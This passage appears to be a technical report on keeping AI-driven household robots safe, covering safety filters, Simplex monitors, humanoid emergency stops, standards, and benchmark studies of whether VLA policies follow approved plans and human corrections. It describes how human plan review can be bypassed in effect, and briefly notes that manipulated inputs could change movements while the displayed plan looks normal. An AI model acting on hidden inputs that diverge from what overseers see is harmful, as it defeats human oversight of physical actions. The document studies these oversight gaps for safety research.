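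Both filters work at 20 Hz, so they check the policy's actions before the joint controller receives them. The calculation for five ellipsoids took about 2 milliseconds on a laptop processor, twice the length of a 1,000 Hz cycle. Park and colleagues' system took 49 of the 50 milliseconds in each step, mostly to find the objects, on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards. Both filters would have to be simplified to run in every cycle of a fast joint controller, but that controller can still enforce fixed limits on speed and torque.

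### A trusted controller in reserve

The Simplex scheme replaces an unsafe controller instead of adjusting its commands. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller with no guarantee of safety, a simple safe controller that can take over, and a monitor that selects which one is active. Engineers originally used the scheme to test new controllers on equipment where a failure would be dangerous.

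The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough for it to recover. Suppose the safe controller only brakes the hand, at 2 m/s². At 1 m/s, the hand needs 25 cm to stop, so the monitor must switch at least 25 cm from the wall, plus about a millimetre for each millisecond of delay. If engineers can only prove that the brakes achieve 1 m/s², the 25 cm becomes 50 cm. The high-performance controller can then use less of the kitchen, even if the brakes are better than proven.

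In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) describe this as the main drawback of Simplex. Safety filters have a different drawback, since their corrections can make a robot switch rapidly back and forth. The researchers' version of Simplex chooses among several safe controllers to suit the situation. It kept a mobile robot safe when they introduced faults and when the high-performance controller was a network trained by imitation.

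Simplex makes review much easier because a person can concentrate on the safe controller and the monitor. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for this reason, since complete verification of realistic learned systems is not yet feasible. However, the monitor depends on its sensors, so if the cameras miss the kettle, the robot may never switch to the safe controller. A humanoid's safe controller also has to keep the robot upright, which is hard for a simple controller to do.

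### Hot tea within every limit

A robot can seriously hurt someone while obeying all its limits on speed, force and distance. To pour tea, it might turn its wrist 60° over two seconds while holding a half-kilogram mug. The joints move slowly and the grip is gentle. The joint commands could be identical whether the tea lands in a person's cup or on their lap, if the two were at the same height. In the GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania makes the same point about pouring hot water.

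Engineers could write a limit for this case by defining $h$ as 20° minus the tilt of the mug. A barrier function could then keep the tilt at 20° or less whenever the mug contains something hot and isn't above a container. But other software would have to recognise the liquid, its temperature and the container, and someone would have to think of each rule beforehand, including one against leaving the mug where a toddler can reach it.

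### When the controller is learned

Reviewing the design beforehand is different when the controller is a neural network. Figure reports that the 10-million-parameter network in Helix 02 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. The company trained it on more than 1,000 hours of human movement data, entirely in simulation, using over 200,000 parallel environments.

An advantage of hand-written code is that people can read it. An engineer can find the line that sets the maximum torque, test it separately and correct it without changing the rest. If a robot falls, the engineer may be able to trace the fall to a particular instruction. The network's individual parameters don't correspond to instructions in this way. Reading them at one a second would take 116 days and reveal almost nothing about when the robot falls. Retraining the network to fix one fault can change many parameters, so the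 engineers have to repeat all the tests.

But code of that size was also hard to verify. A careful reading would take one person about 14 working weeks at 200 lines an hour. The reader would then have to work out how the parts interact, and just 20 independent yes-or-no conditions allow more than a million combinations. Even code with no programming errors can fail if its programmers assumed the wrong friction between the foot and the floor.

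Engineers can test a network of this kind on many simulated robots at once. To show with 95% confidence that a robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours, they need about 3,000 hours without a fall. With 200,000 simulated robots running at normal speed, that takes less than a minute. These tests cover only the floors, loads and faults that the simulator includes, so engineers also need long trials on physical robots.

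Figure's announcement doesn't compare the two controllers' fall rates or test results, so it is unclear whether the change made its robots safer. A reviewer probably loses less than it seems when unreadable numbers replace readable code, but only if the robot also has separate limits that the network can't override. The network receives the state of the joints and the body's motion but no camera images, so it can't detect on its own whether a child is standing nearby.

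### Emergency stops

An emergency stop on a fixed industrial arm can simply cut power to the motors. The base is bolted to the floor, and many arms have brakes that clamp the joints when the power goes off. Other stops slow the arm first, then either cut the power or leave it on so the motors can hold the arm still.

Cutting the power can topple a humanoid, because it needs its motors to balance. Synapticon, which sells motor-control systems, warns in *Humanoid Robot Safety* that the standard function for removing motor torque does not work for two-legged robots. The humanoids that Prather and Keller (2025) surveyed in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* weigh 66 kg on average and could trap a child or an elderly person when they fall. A Mint article from the *Wall Street Journal* reports that some newer models weigh close to 90 kg. Manufacturers interviewed for the article knew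 of no serious injuries so far.

If the robot is leaning by 5° when its motors go limp, and its mass is concentrated a metre above the floor, it falls flat in about 1.2 seconds. A person nearby who takes 0.55 seconds to react has about 0.6 seconds left to move away.

Some legged robots therefore use damping, in which the joints resist movement but no longer follow commands, so the robot sinks instead of dropping. Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency stop procedures* describes a stop button that triggers damping on a legged robot. The manual tells users to allow about a metre for safety-related stops on flat ground, and more on slopes.

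Humanoids usually respond to a stop command with a fixed manoeuvre, without checking whether the manoeuvre can work from their current position. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) proposes a network that estimates whether the robot can stop safely. If it can, a learned policy carries out the stop. If not, the robot switches to damping. Neura Robotics has a similar plan for its 80 kg humanoid, according to the company's founder. After a fault, the robot would first try to regain its balance, and if that failed, it would collapse onto itself to avoid falling outwards.

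The tea robot has a wheeled base, so it is much less likely to topple. But its arms may sag when the power goes off, and a sudden halt can spill the tea. The safest stop for this robot might be to slow down over half a second and keep holding the mug.

### The standard for robots that balance

Prather and Keller point out that most robot safety standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without power. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) published a new edition of its main industrial robot standard in February 2025. It is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that must balance actively.

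ISO lists that standard as a committee draft under consultation. After the committee agrees on a text, the wider organisation still has to comment and vote on it. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, and the *Wall Street Journal* reports that publication is expected by mid-2028.

Once finished, the standard will apply to industrial workplaces that bar or restrict public access. It won't cover household humanoids, for which ISO points to other standards such as ISO 13482, or dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal. A second part will deal with how companies integrate balancing robots into a particular workplace.

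### Nvidia's Halos

NVIDIA (2026) announced Halos for Robotics on 22 June 2026. It combines a computer for robots with safety software and a laboratory that inspects how other companies use them. Part of the computer's chip, which the company calls a safety island, has its own power, clock and connections, and can keep working when the main processor, which runs the AI models, fails.

Halos can also use cameras mounted around a workplace. In a warehouse design that NVIDIA describes, AI software tracks people and vehicles in the video, and a small program on the safety island decides what the robot may do. The program has a fixed set of states and rules, so a person can inspect it much more easily than the AI software. The program can stop the robot, change its speed, or temporarily switch off some of the robot's own safety functions when the cameras show the area is clear.

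Switching off safety functions is useful for a forklift inside a trailer, where the sensors mistake the walls for obstacles and keep stopping it. But people's safety then depends on the cameras and the AI software. Another program checks for blocked cameras, poor light and other unfamiliar conditions. The forklift's own safety functions come back on when that program finds a problem or when a worker enters the loading area.

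The core software and the camera system were in early access at the June launch. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, was the first company to adopt parts of Halos, for a system that detects people near the robot. NVIDIA still had to inspect Digit's safety software, and an outside body then had to certify it.

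## What does an approved plan leave undecided?

Real robots sometimes depart from their plans, but suppose the tea robot always does what its plan specifies, such as picking up the mug when the next subtask is "pick up the mug". It could still hurt someone while following an approved plan, because the plan's words don't specify most of the movement.

### Many ways to carry out one plan

The tea plan has six subtasks. Suppose the robot can do each one in ten noticeably different ways, for example by grasping the mug by its handle or its body, from the left or the right, quickly or slowly. The robot could then bring the tea in a million ways that all match the plan. The true number is far larger, because the minute of movement contains 42,000 joint targets. A person who approves the plan approves all of these versions, including any that swing a full mug over a sleeping baby.

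Write $a$ for the approved plan, $m$ for one of the movement sequences that fit it, and $H$ for harm. The risk that remains after approval is

$$P(H \mid a) = \sum_m P(m \mid a)\,P(H \mid m)$$

where $P(m \mid a)$ is the chance that the robot carries out the plan in that particular way, and $P(H \mid m)$ is the chance that doing so causes harm. The reviewer's approval changes neither of these.

Suppose the short route to the chair passes over the seated person's lap and a longer one goes around. The action policy takes the short route 10% of the time. The chance of spilling tea on the person is 2% on the short route and 0.1% on the long one, so the total risk is 0.29%, and more than two thirds of it comes from the short route. A reviewer who sees only "carry it to the chair" can't tell which route the robot will take, and spending longer on those words doesn't reduce the risk.

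The reviewer can reject the plan, which removes the risk but means the person doesn't get the tea. They can also add a condition, such as "keep the mug away from the person's lap until the handover". The risk then falls to 0.10% if the policy always follows the condition, or to 0.12% if it still takes the short route in one of every ten cases where it would have done so before.

Reviewing plans is still worthwhile because rejecting the obviously bad ones lowers the average risk. But a plan approved unchanged is as risky as it would have been without review.

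Listing safety conditions can make a model's plans much safer. *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on planning household tasks in a simulator. With only a general reminder about safety, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 81% of the tasks, but only 34% without breaking a safety condition. When the prompt listed the conditions, the share completed safely rose to 67.5%, while overall completion fell to 76%. The researchers supplied the full list, but a reviewer at home would have to think of each condition without help.

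### Path, speed and grip

A subtask's description can be accurate and sound harmless even when the movement is risky. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot that completed its task of lifting a pot, but its arm was too close to a hazard for 62% of the run. The arm was too near a heated area for about 40% of the time and had too little clearance for about 60%, and at one point it broke the hard limit on clearance. Someone who approved "lift the pot" would have had no reason to expect this.

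The plan's instruction to "carry it to the chair" also leaves open how fast the hand moves and how abruptly it stops. Suppose the mug is 8 cm wide and the tea comes to 1 cm below the rim. When the hand speeds up or brakes at a rate $A$, the surface of the tea tilts by an angle whose tangent is $A/g$. The tea reaches the rim when the tangent is 1/4, which happens at about 2.5 m/s². A hand moving at 1 m/s therefore needs at least 0.4 seconds to stop without a spill, and somewhat longer in practice because tea sloshes.

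An approved step such as "grasp the mug" doesn't specify how hard to squeeze. To hold a half-kilogram mug between two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.3, the robot has to press with about 8 newtons on each side. If the mug is wet and the coefficient is 0.15, it needs about 16 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. The planner can't easily determine the required force from camera images. Gao and colleagues note that a small push can reveal how an object responds to force, but by then the robot has already started the approved step.

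Excessive force can also come and go too quickly for a person to step in. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked simulated runs of VLA policies against eight kinds of limit, including a ceiling of 200 newtons on contact force. When a run broke a force limit, the longest stretch above it typically lasted one control step in tabletop tasks and four in kitchen tasks, or at most 200 milliseconds. Tilting a held object or pushing another object aside typically lasted more than 20 steps, so a person watching would have a better chance of noticing.

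### Placement and side effects

Suppose the person asks the robot to put the mug on a side table that is 40 cm square. Three quarters of the tabletop is within 10 cm of an edge, where an elbow could easily knock the mug off. The handle might stick out over the edge, or the mug might stand on a letter. All of these placements would complete "put the mug on the side table".

The robot can also disturb things that the plan doesn't mention. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in simulated homes that contain 96 objects on average. The tea plan names perhaps four things: the counter, the mug, the chair and the person. In a home like these, the robot could knock over, scratch or break more than 90 other objects without departing from its plan.

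Common tests of robots have the same gap. *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (2026) points out that in a leading set of simulated household tasks, a robot slicing vegetables can drop the knife on the floor or hit the furniture and still get full marks.

Fan and colleagues count side effects, treating any movement of a bystander object by more than 5 mm as a violation. That seems too strict for a spoon but reasonable for a lit candle. A reviewer could make that distinction by adding "don't touch the candle" to the plan, if they had noticed the candle.

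### Events after approval

The scene can change after the review as well as during it, while the robot is carrying out the plan. The busy kitchen described earlier had a relevant change every 30 seconds on average. In a calmer home, suppose a relevant change happens every 300 seconds on average, at random. The probability that at least one change overtakes an approval lasting $t$ seconds is

$$1 - e^{-t/300}$$

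The last column of the table shows the average time the robot would spend acting on an outdated approval in each minute of movement. The calculation assumes that reviews are instant and that every new approval takes account of all earlier changes.

| One approval covers | Chance that a change overtakes it | Time on an outdated approval, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.3% | 0.1 s |
| 10 s (one subtask) | 3.3% | 1.0 s |
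| 60 s (the whole task) | 18% | 5.6 s |

With shorter approvals, someone looks at the scene again sooner after it changes, but the changes are no rarer. The chance of at least one change during the minute is 18% in every row. In the busy kitchen, the scene would change during 86% of one-minute approvals.

These figures are not probabilities of harm. The change might only be a chair that has moved a few centimetres, which the action policy can probably handle by itself because it keeps receiving new images. If a toddler has walked in, the policy may steer around the toddler, but the planner or a person should decide whether the robot should still be carrying hot tea through the room.

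An approval can also become outdated when nothing in the home has changed. In an example from Lu and colleagues, a robot has to put an apple on a plate, opens the cabinet, and finds that the plate is dirty. Nobody could have seen this when the robot proposed its plan. The simulator used for these tests includes such discoveries but not people who move around and change things, so the results probably leave out many events that would make an approval outdated in a real home.

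### Where each hazard first becomes visible

The next table shows the earliest output in which an attentive reviewer could notice each hazard, assuming that the planner writes in plain language, the reviewer can see the current scene, and software turns action chunks into previews of the movement.

| Hazard | First visible at | What the reviewer would notice |
|---|---|---|
| The robot gives hot tea to a toddler | planner | the person named in the last step |
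| It adds drain cleaner instead of milk | planner | the name of the bottle |
| It leaves the stove on | planner | no step that turns it off |
| It microwaves a mug with a metal spoon inside | planner | no step that takes the spoon out |
| The mug passes over someone's lap | action policy | the path on the camera image |
| The elbow hits a glass | action policy | a simulated replay of the whole arm |
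| The tea spills when the hand brakes | action policy | a sudden drop in the hand's speed |
| The mug ends up at the edge of the table | action policy | the hand's position when it lets go |
| The mug slips through the fingers | joint controller | touch and torque readings |
| The arm presses too hard against a cupboard | joint controller | the estimated outside force |
| A child runs up after the approval | no approved output | the child, on camera or in the room |

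The hazards at the joint controller become visible only when they are already happening, so for those, people have to rely on software limits.

Fan and colleagues check eight kinds of limit: three types of contact force, the movement of other objects, the tilt of a held object, slipping, joint torque, and contact between parts of the robot's own arm. None of these would show up in a subtask, so even a reviewer who read every subtask perfectly would have no direct way of predicting a violation.

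### What smaller steps can hide

More detailed review isn't always better, because the first four hazards in the table are hard or impossible to see in the robot's movements. Suppose the robot tilts a bottle over the mug for two seconds. As in the earlier pouring example, the joint angles don't show what the liquid is, so a person who checks one second of movement at a time would see only a steady hand. A person who read the instruction "add drain cleaner to the tea" would know enough to stop the robot.

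The order of the steps can also cause harm. Suppose the robot puts an apple on a stained plate and then wipes the plate. Both actions are ordinary and the plate ends up clean, but the apple has touched the stain. Lu and colleagues use this example to explain why a safety check at the end of a task isn't enough. A reviewer who sees only the wiping movement would also miss the problem.

In other cases, the harm comes from a missing step. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) includes 50 long tasks of this type. In one, the robot must cook a potato on the stove and then water a plant, turning the burner off within two steps of turning it on. With GPT-4 as the language model, an agent design called ProgPrompt completed 73% of the long tasks, almost a third of those unsafely. Another design, KARMA, completed 81%, about one in seven of those unsafely.

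Missing steps may account for a large share of household hazards. About 76% of the risks in the tests by Lu and colleagues require the robot to follow a risky step with another action, such as turning off the stove. In the scenes that Farag and colleagues built, about 7 of the 12 hazards in an average task can remain after the robot has finished. A person who approves "turn on the stove" can't tell from that step alone whether the robot will turn it off. The researchers chose which hazards to include, so these shares may differ in real homes.

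Checking each step separately can also produce many false alarms. Farag and colleagues asked nine language models to judge whether single actions were safe in a described scene. Google's Gemini 3 Pro caught 99% of the unsafe actions but also rejected 23% of the safe ones. At that rate, a harmless plan with 21 steps would cause almost five false alarms. The test examples were unusually varied and half were unsafe, so everyday steps would probably cause fewer.

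Yin and colleagues tested a filter of this type, in which GPT-4 inspected each step before the robot carried it out and stopped the robot if the step seemed unsafe. They report that the filter did not significantly improve safety without making the agents worse at planning. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a person might do better, but a person would also get tired of stopping a robot needlessly five times per task.

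Choosing how finely to review a robot's actions is therefore a trade-off. A reviewer who switches from reading plans to watching one-second previews can see that the robot's elbow is about to hit a glass, but can no longer see why it is reaching for the bottle.

### How benchmarks score plans and movements

A direct test of what plan review misses would take plans that a reviewer had judged safe and count how many led to unsafe movements. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) surveys the tests and metrics in this field, and none in its summary tables does this. *AGENTSAFE*, listed below, is among the closest in design because it scores perception, planning and execution separately, but it starts from hazardous instructions rather than approved plans.

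| Benchmark | Date | Design | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafeAgentBench* (Yin and colleagues) | December 2024 | 750 household tasks, 450 of them hazardous; scores refusals, written plans and the resulting state of the home | the best of nine agent designs refused only 10% of detailed hazardous tasks |
| *IS-Bench* (Lu and colleagues) | June 2025 | 161 scenarios with 388 risks; scores the hazards a model names beforehand and its safety during the task | GPT-4o completed 81% of tasks, 34% of them all safely |
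| *AGENTSAFE* (2025) | June 2025 | 45 scenarios and 1,350 hazardous tasks; scores three stages separately | some models that perceived scenes well refused almost nothing |
| *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu and colleagues) | June 2026 | 66 scenarios; scores success and safety during movement | the best of four fully tested policies completed 48% of runs, an eighth of those unsafely |
| *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan and colleagues) | June 2026 | 24 policies on existing tabletop and kitchen tasks; scores limits on movement | 38–56% of successful kitchen runs broke at least one limit |
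| *CAPSafe* (Farag and colleagues) | October 2026 | 1,000 single actions and 243 long tasks, all in text; scores both | the best model completed 78% of long tasks safely |

Two other well-known projects each cover one side. ASIMOV (2025) scores the share of a model's decisions that comply with written safety rules. SafeVLA (2025) is mainly a training method, but Fan and colleagues explain that it scores execution by adding up the cost of safety violations while a policy acts in its own simulated environment.

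The results of Yin and colleagues allow a rough comparison between plans and outcomes. For hazardous tasks with detailed instructions, they checked whether the simulated home reached the harmful end state, and separately asked GPT-4 whether the written plan would achieve it. With an agent design named Lota-Bench, the home reached that state in 60% of tasks, while GPT-4 predicted it in 38%. If both figures cover the same tasks, at least 22% of tasks ended in harm that GPT-4 hadn't predicted from the plan. With ProgPrompt, GPT-4 predicted the harmful state more often than the simulated home reached it (68% of tasks versus 51%).

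However, GPT-4 was judging whether the plans would work, and the instructions were openly dangerous, so a human reviewer would have had good reason to reject even the plans GPT-4 expected to fail. The simulator also has faults, such as accidental collisions, that can make a workable plan fail. In this benchmark, "execution" means that ordinary software carries out each step, with no action policy that could choose a bad path or grip.

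The kitchen results from Fan and colleagues are probably the best available substitute. The tasks are ordinary, such as moving an object from the counter to a cabinet, and most reviewers would approve them. Counting only successful runs roughly assumes that the robot obeyed its instructions. On that reading, 38 to 56% of runs that did what a reasonable reviewer would have approved still broke a safety limit. The policy with the highest success rate, from Xiaomi, completed 82% of its runs and broke a limit in 46% of those.

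Many of the violations may be minor, because pushing a bystander object by 6 mm counts as one, so the violation rate doesn't mean that half of all approved plans would hurt someone. In one task, taking an object out of a drawer and putting it on the counter, every successful run of every policy broke at least one limit, so either the limits are too strict for that task or the task is hard to do without heavy contact. The simulated scenes contain no people, and the limits do not cover burns or actual spills.

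Much less evidence comes from physical robots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety tests for robots and similar agents are still concentrated in household simulators. In a small trial on a real robot arm, Fan and colleagues judged from video that 4 of 26 successful runs were unsafe, using only two of their eight kinds of limit.

They also showed that developers can reduce this risk without changing the instructions. They paired safe and unsafe runs of the π0.5 policy that both succeeded from the same starting position, then trained the policy to prefer the safe run. On new test runs, the share without a violation rose from 85% to an average of 91%, while success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. The training changed $P(m \mid a)$ in the formula, which a person who only approves plans cannot change.

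## Does the robot do what the approved plan says?

A robot does not always do what its approved plan says, and one that appears to follow its plan may not be using it. Plan-action faithfulness is the degree to which a robot's movements achieve what its stated plan says. Researchers measure it in two ways. They can compare the plan with the outcome, for example by checking whether a robot that wrote "pick up the soup" ended up holding the soup. Or they can change only the plan and see whether the movements change.

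The second test is necessary because a plan and a movement can agree without one causing the other. If the tea robot's planner and action policy both receive an image of a single mug on the counter, the planner will write "grasp the mug" and the policy will reach for it, even if the policy never learned to use the planner's words. The reviewer would discover this only by changing the plan and seeing the arm do the same thing.

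### Why a policy can ignore its plan

An action policy usually receives the camera images, and often the person's original request, along with the planner's step. Developers train it to imitate recorded demonstrations, penalising only movements that differ from the recorded ones. If the images are enough to predict the recorded movement, the words don't improve the policy's predictions.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit:

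$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is how much the instruction $\ell$ reveals about the action $a$ beyond what the image $v$ shows. The right side is how uncertain the instruction remains once the image is known. If four instructions are equally common for the same kitchen scene, the right side is 2 bits. If every picture of a mug on the counter comes with "pick up the mug", the right side is zero, and the policy can't learn to use the instruction from those recordings.

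To see how often this happens, Lian and colleagues trained versions of a VLA that never received an instruction and compared them with the normal version. Four of the tests come from LIBERO, a widely used collection of simulated tabletop tasks.

| Simulated test | Success with instructions | Success without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 24 tabletop tasks with a humanoid | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
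| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first four tests, a policy can nearly always tell the task from the scene. In LIBERO Goal, ten tasks share one kitchen, and 9.8% is about what a policy would score by guessing which of the ten was wanted. The normal version scored 97.4% in the same row, which is evidence that VLAs can use language. The comparison shows that a policy can pass most of these tests without reading the instructions, but not that a policy trained with instructions ignores them.

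Training data also contain far more images than words. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, note that one recording can hold hundreds or thousands of image-action pairs but usually has a single instruction. They trained a small VLA on simple movements, such as lowering an object, and then gave it instructions with different images, 100 cases for each type. With the matching image, the predicted movement went in the instructed direction in 98% of cases. Without an image, this fell to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it fell to 35%, so the prediction usually matched the image when the image and instruction conflicted.

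Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found the same behaviour in policies that score above 90% on LIBERO. When they replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with "xxx", the robot made nearly the same movements and still reached for the salad dressing. When they removed the salad dressing, the robot grasped at the empty spot. LIBERO's test tasks are almost identical to its training tasks, so a high score can come from memorised movements.

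An attacker could exploit this dependence on images. The survey by Li and colleagues describes how manipulated inputs can change a policy's movements. During such an attack, the plan on the reviewer's screen could still look normal.

### Erasing the waypoints

*Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests most directly whether a policy uses its plan. The researchers adapted π0.5 so that its vision-language part acts as a planner and writes up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint gives a target position, whether the gripper should be open or closed, and how many control steps the movement should take. A 300-million-parameter action policy, which also receives the images and the original instruction, then produces the movements towards each waypoint. The researchers built this system for the experiment, so the results do not describe the released π0.5.

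They used two measures. Sensitivity compares the effect of a changed waypoint with the effect of chance, since the policy builds its movements from random numbers:

$$S = \frac{\text{typical change in movement when the waypoint changes}}{\text{typical change when only the random numbers change}}$$

Utility is the success rate with the plan intact minus the success rate with its endpoints erased. The researchers erased an endpoint by replacing the target position with the position where that part of the movement began, so the plan was for the hand to stay where it was.

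Erasing the endpoint changed the movements 0.6% as much as drawing new random numbers did. If new random numbers typically shifted the tea robot's hand by 5 mm, replacing "go to the mug" with "stay here" would shift it by 0.03 mm. The success rate on LIBERO Long was the same with and without the endpoints, so their utility was zero.

Swapping the main camera image changed the policy's movements by 281% of the random variation, and swapping the instruction changed them by 158%. Making a waypoint in the plan last four steps longer changed them by 19%. The policy therefore took its destination from the images and the instruction, and used the plan slightly for timing.

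A reviewer could still stop this robot by withholding approval, if the software waits for it. But moving a waypoint to keep the mug away from someone's lap would barely change the route, and the reviewer couldn't tell that from the screen.

Xie and colleagues first tried to fix this by feeding the waypoint into every layer of the action policy. The training waypoints came from the recorded movements themselves, so the distance to the next waypoint was almost exactly the sum of the movements the policy had to predict. The policy learned to divide up that distance without properly using information about the scene. It then depended heavily on the waypoints but rarely finished a task.

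Their working version, normalized goal modulation, also feeds the waypoint into every layer, but with three restrictions:

- The extra route is active only while the policy is working out the rough shape of a movement, so the final details have to come from the images.
- During training, the software adds random errors to the waypoints, so the policy can't simply copy them.
- In 15% of training examples, the software removes the waypoint completely.

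| How the policy receives the waypoint | Success with the plan intact | Sensitivity to the endpoint | Success lost when endpoints are erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an ordinary input | 91.0% | 0.6% | 0 points |
| In every layer, without restrictions | 15% | 348% | 14 points |
| Normalized goal modulation | 96.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 points |

The middle row shows why sensitivity alone isn't enough. A policy can follow its waypoints so rigidly that it misses the mug whenever a waypoint is slightly off.

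Even the repaired policy succeeded in about 89% of attempts with its endpoints erased. Telling the hand to stay put changed the movements less than half as much as new random numbers did. So a reviewer who moved a waypoint by a few centimetres probably couldn't rely on the arm to follow, although the study tested erased endpoints, not edited ones.

The researchers trained each version only once and ran the erasure test only in simulation. On a physical robot with two arms, the repaired version completed 51 of 60 trials and the same system without the repair completed 46, a difference too small to mean much. That robot also wrote a new plan after carrying out only the first waypoint, or about half a second of movement, so it would never use most of the waypoints a reviewer saw.

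### Correct plans, wrong movements

A policy may also use its plan but fail to carry it out. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0 that writes a list of steps, notes which ones it has finished, states the next one, and then moves. On ten familiar simulated tasks, its written plans were 100% correct, and most failures came from the movements. In one example, the written step was to pick up the soup, but the robot grasped the cream cheese.

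A person who read every one of those plans would have found nothing to correct. For a reviewer, picking up the cream cheese is a worse failure than grasping the soup clumsily, because the robot is competently doing something that nobody approved. This hardly matters with food in a basket, but the same mistake could lead the tea robot to pick up the wrong bottle.

Wu and colleagues' remedy checks the movements against the text before the robot moves:

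1. The model writes the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten candidate movement sequences from different random numbers, and a simulator plays each one through to the point where the model would write another step.
3. A vision-language model, GPT-4o, looks at the first image of the task, the predicted final image and the written step, and answers whether the step has been achieved.
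4. The robot carries out the first candidate that passes.

This raised success on familiar tasks by 8%, to between 94% and 97% depending on the training data. On new combinations of familiar skills, the method did up to 15% better than earlier approaches. When the camera angle and background changed, success fell to 45%, still well ahead of the next-best method. With ten candidates, the reported latency was 347 milliseconds, about a ninth of the 3 seconds assumed for a human review.

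The method can only choose among the movements the policy proposes. If each of ten candidates independently has a 20% chance of matching the step, at least one will match 89% of the time. If the chance is 2%, at least one will match only 18% of the time.

The checker's mistakes also matter more when good candidates are rare. If the checker accepts every good candidate and wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones, an accepted candidate is good 83% of the time in the first case and 29% in the second. So the check helps least with policies that seldom follow their plans, even though reviewers need it most for those policies.

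GPT-4o is also shown only the beginning and end of a movement, so one that carries hot tea over someone's lap and sets it down in the right place would pass.

The larger obstacle is that the method was tested in simulation. It predicted each outcome by running copies of the same simulated world, so its predictions were far better than they could be in a real kitchen. Wu and colleagues suggest that a physical robot could use a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, but either would have the weaknesses of the simulated and video previews described earlier.

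### When someone adds a correction

Reviewers will often want to keep a step but change how the robot does it, for example by adding "keep the mug upright". In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether policies use such advice. They separated instructions about what to do, such as "put the carrot on the plate", from instructions about how to do it, such as "grasp the carrot by its green end".

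They collected failed attempts at simple simulated tasks and had one of Google's Gemini models watch each failure and write a correction of one or two sentences. In a manual check, 44 of 50 corrections matched what had gone wrong. The robot then tried again from the same starting position in three ways: with the correction, with the opposite advice, and with no advice but new random numbers.

| Second attempt | Three general VLAs, 390 failures | Two VLAs designed to follow instructions better, 294 failures |
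|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | 28.2% succeeded | 11.2% succeeded |
| With the correction | 12.8% | 6.8% |
| With the inverted correction | 11.8% | 3.4% |

The comparison with plain retries is slightly biased against the corrections, because the corrected attempts reused the random numbers that had already led to a failure, while the retries used new ones. The comparison between the two kinds of advice doesn't have this problem. Among the general VLAs, good advice turned 50 failed runs into successes, and opposite advice did so for 46. For the two VLAs designed to follow instructions, the counts were 20 and 10, but the difference was not statistically significant for either model on its own.

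In the earlier example of two routes to the chair, a condition about the person's lap cut the risk of a spill by about two thirds, but only if the policy followed it. If the policy responds to the condition as these VLAs responded to their corrections, the risk hardly changes, and the reviewer wrongly believes it has fallen.

Extra advice can lower a robot's success rate. In another test, a second model watched the robot and added an instruction at every check, and average success for the general VLAs fell from 69.4% to 56.5%. When the second model added instructions only after detecting a failure, success was 68.2%, about the same as with no advice. Some of the advice may have been wrong, because a fairly small model wrote it while the robot was moving. Still, a reviewer who adds a helpful remark to every step could plausibly make the tea robot perform worse.

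Park and colleagues suspected the training data, in which one instruction usually covers a whole recording. They used another model to write a sentence describing the movement in each segment, which gave 272,662 instructions for 43,771 recordings, or about six per recording. They then retrained the five VLAs on the same movements with these instructions.

The retrained policies moved in the direction that a correction specified in about 84% of cases. Policies with the same amount of extra training on the original instructions did so in about 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Constant advice now reduced average success by only 2 points instead of 13. But on average, corrections turned fewer failures into successes than plain retries did, 12.1% against 14.4%, so moving as the corrections specified did not reliably help the robot finish.

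The retrained policies also failed to meet harder conditions. In one task, the instruction told the robot to approach a carrot from a particular side because an invisible barrier blocked the other. In every run where the robot picked up the carrot, it passed over the barrier. An invisible barrier is an unusual hazard, but it tests whether the words alone can change the route. When told which end of the carrot to grasp or which half of a towel to use, the policies complied about as often as they would by chance.

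The richer instructions mostly described directions and rarely mentioned which part of an object to grasp or which side to approach from. After such training, "move left" might therefore work while "keep the mug upright" has no effect. Park and colleagues did not test a condition about tilt, so this is a guess from the pattern of their results.

### Policies that move when they should not

Rejecting a step raises a different problem, because the policy may act even when it has no instruction. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six trained policies an empty instruction in the LIBERO Goal kitchen, with 200 runs each. All six moved in every run. Five of them completed an unrequested task in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs, and π0.5 had the highest rate. The sixth rarely completed a task but nearly always touched the stove.

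Demonstrations begin with an instruction and end when the robot has completed it, so they contain no examples of a robot waiting for an instruction. Some developers also delete the moments when the robot stands still.

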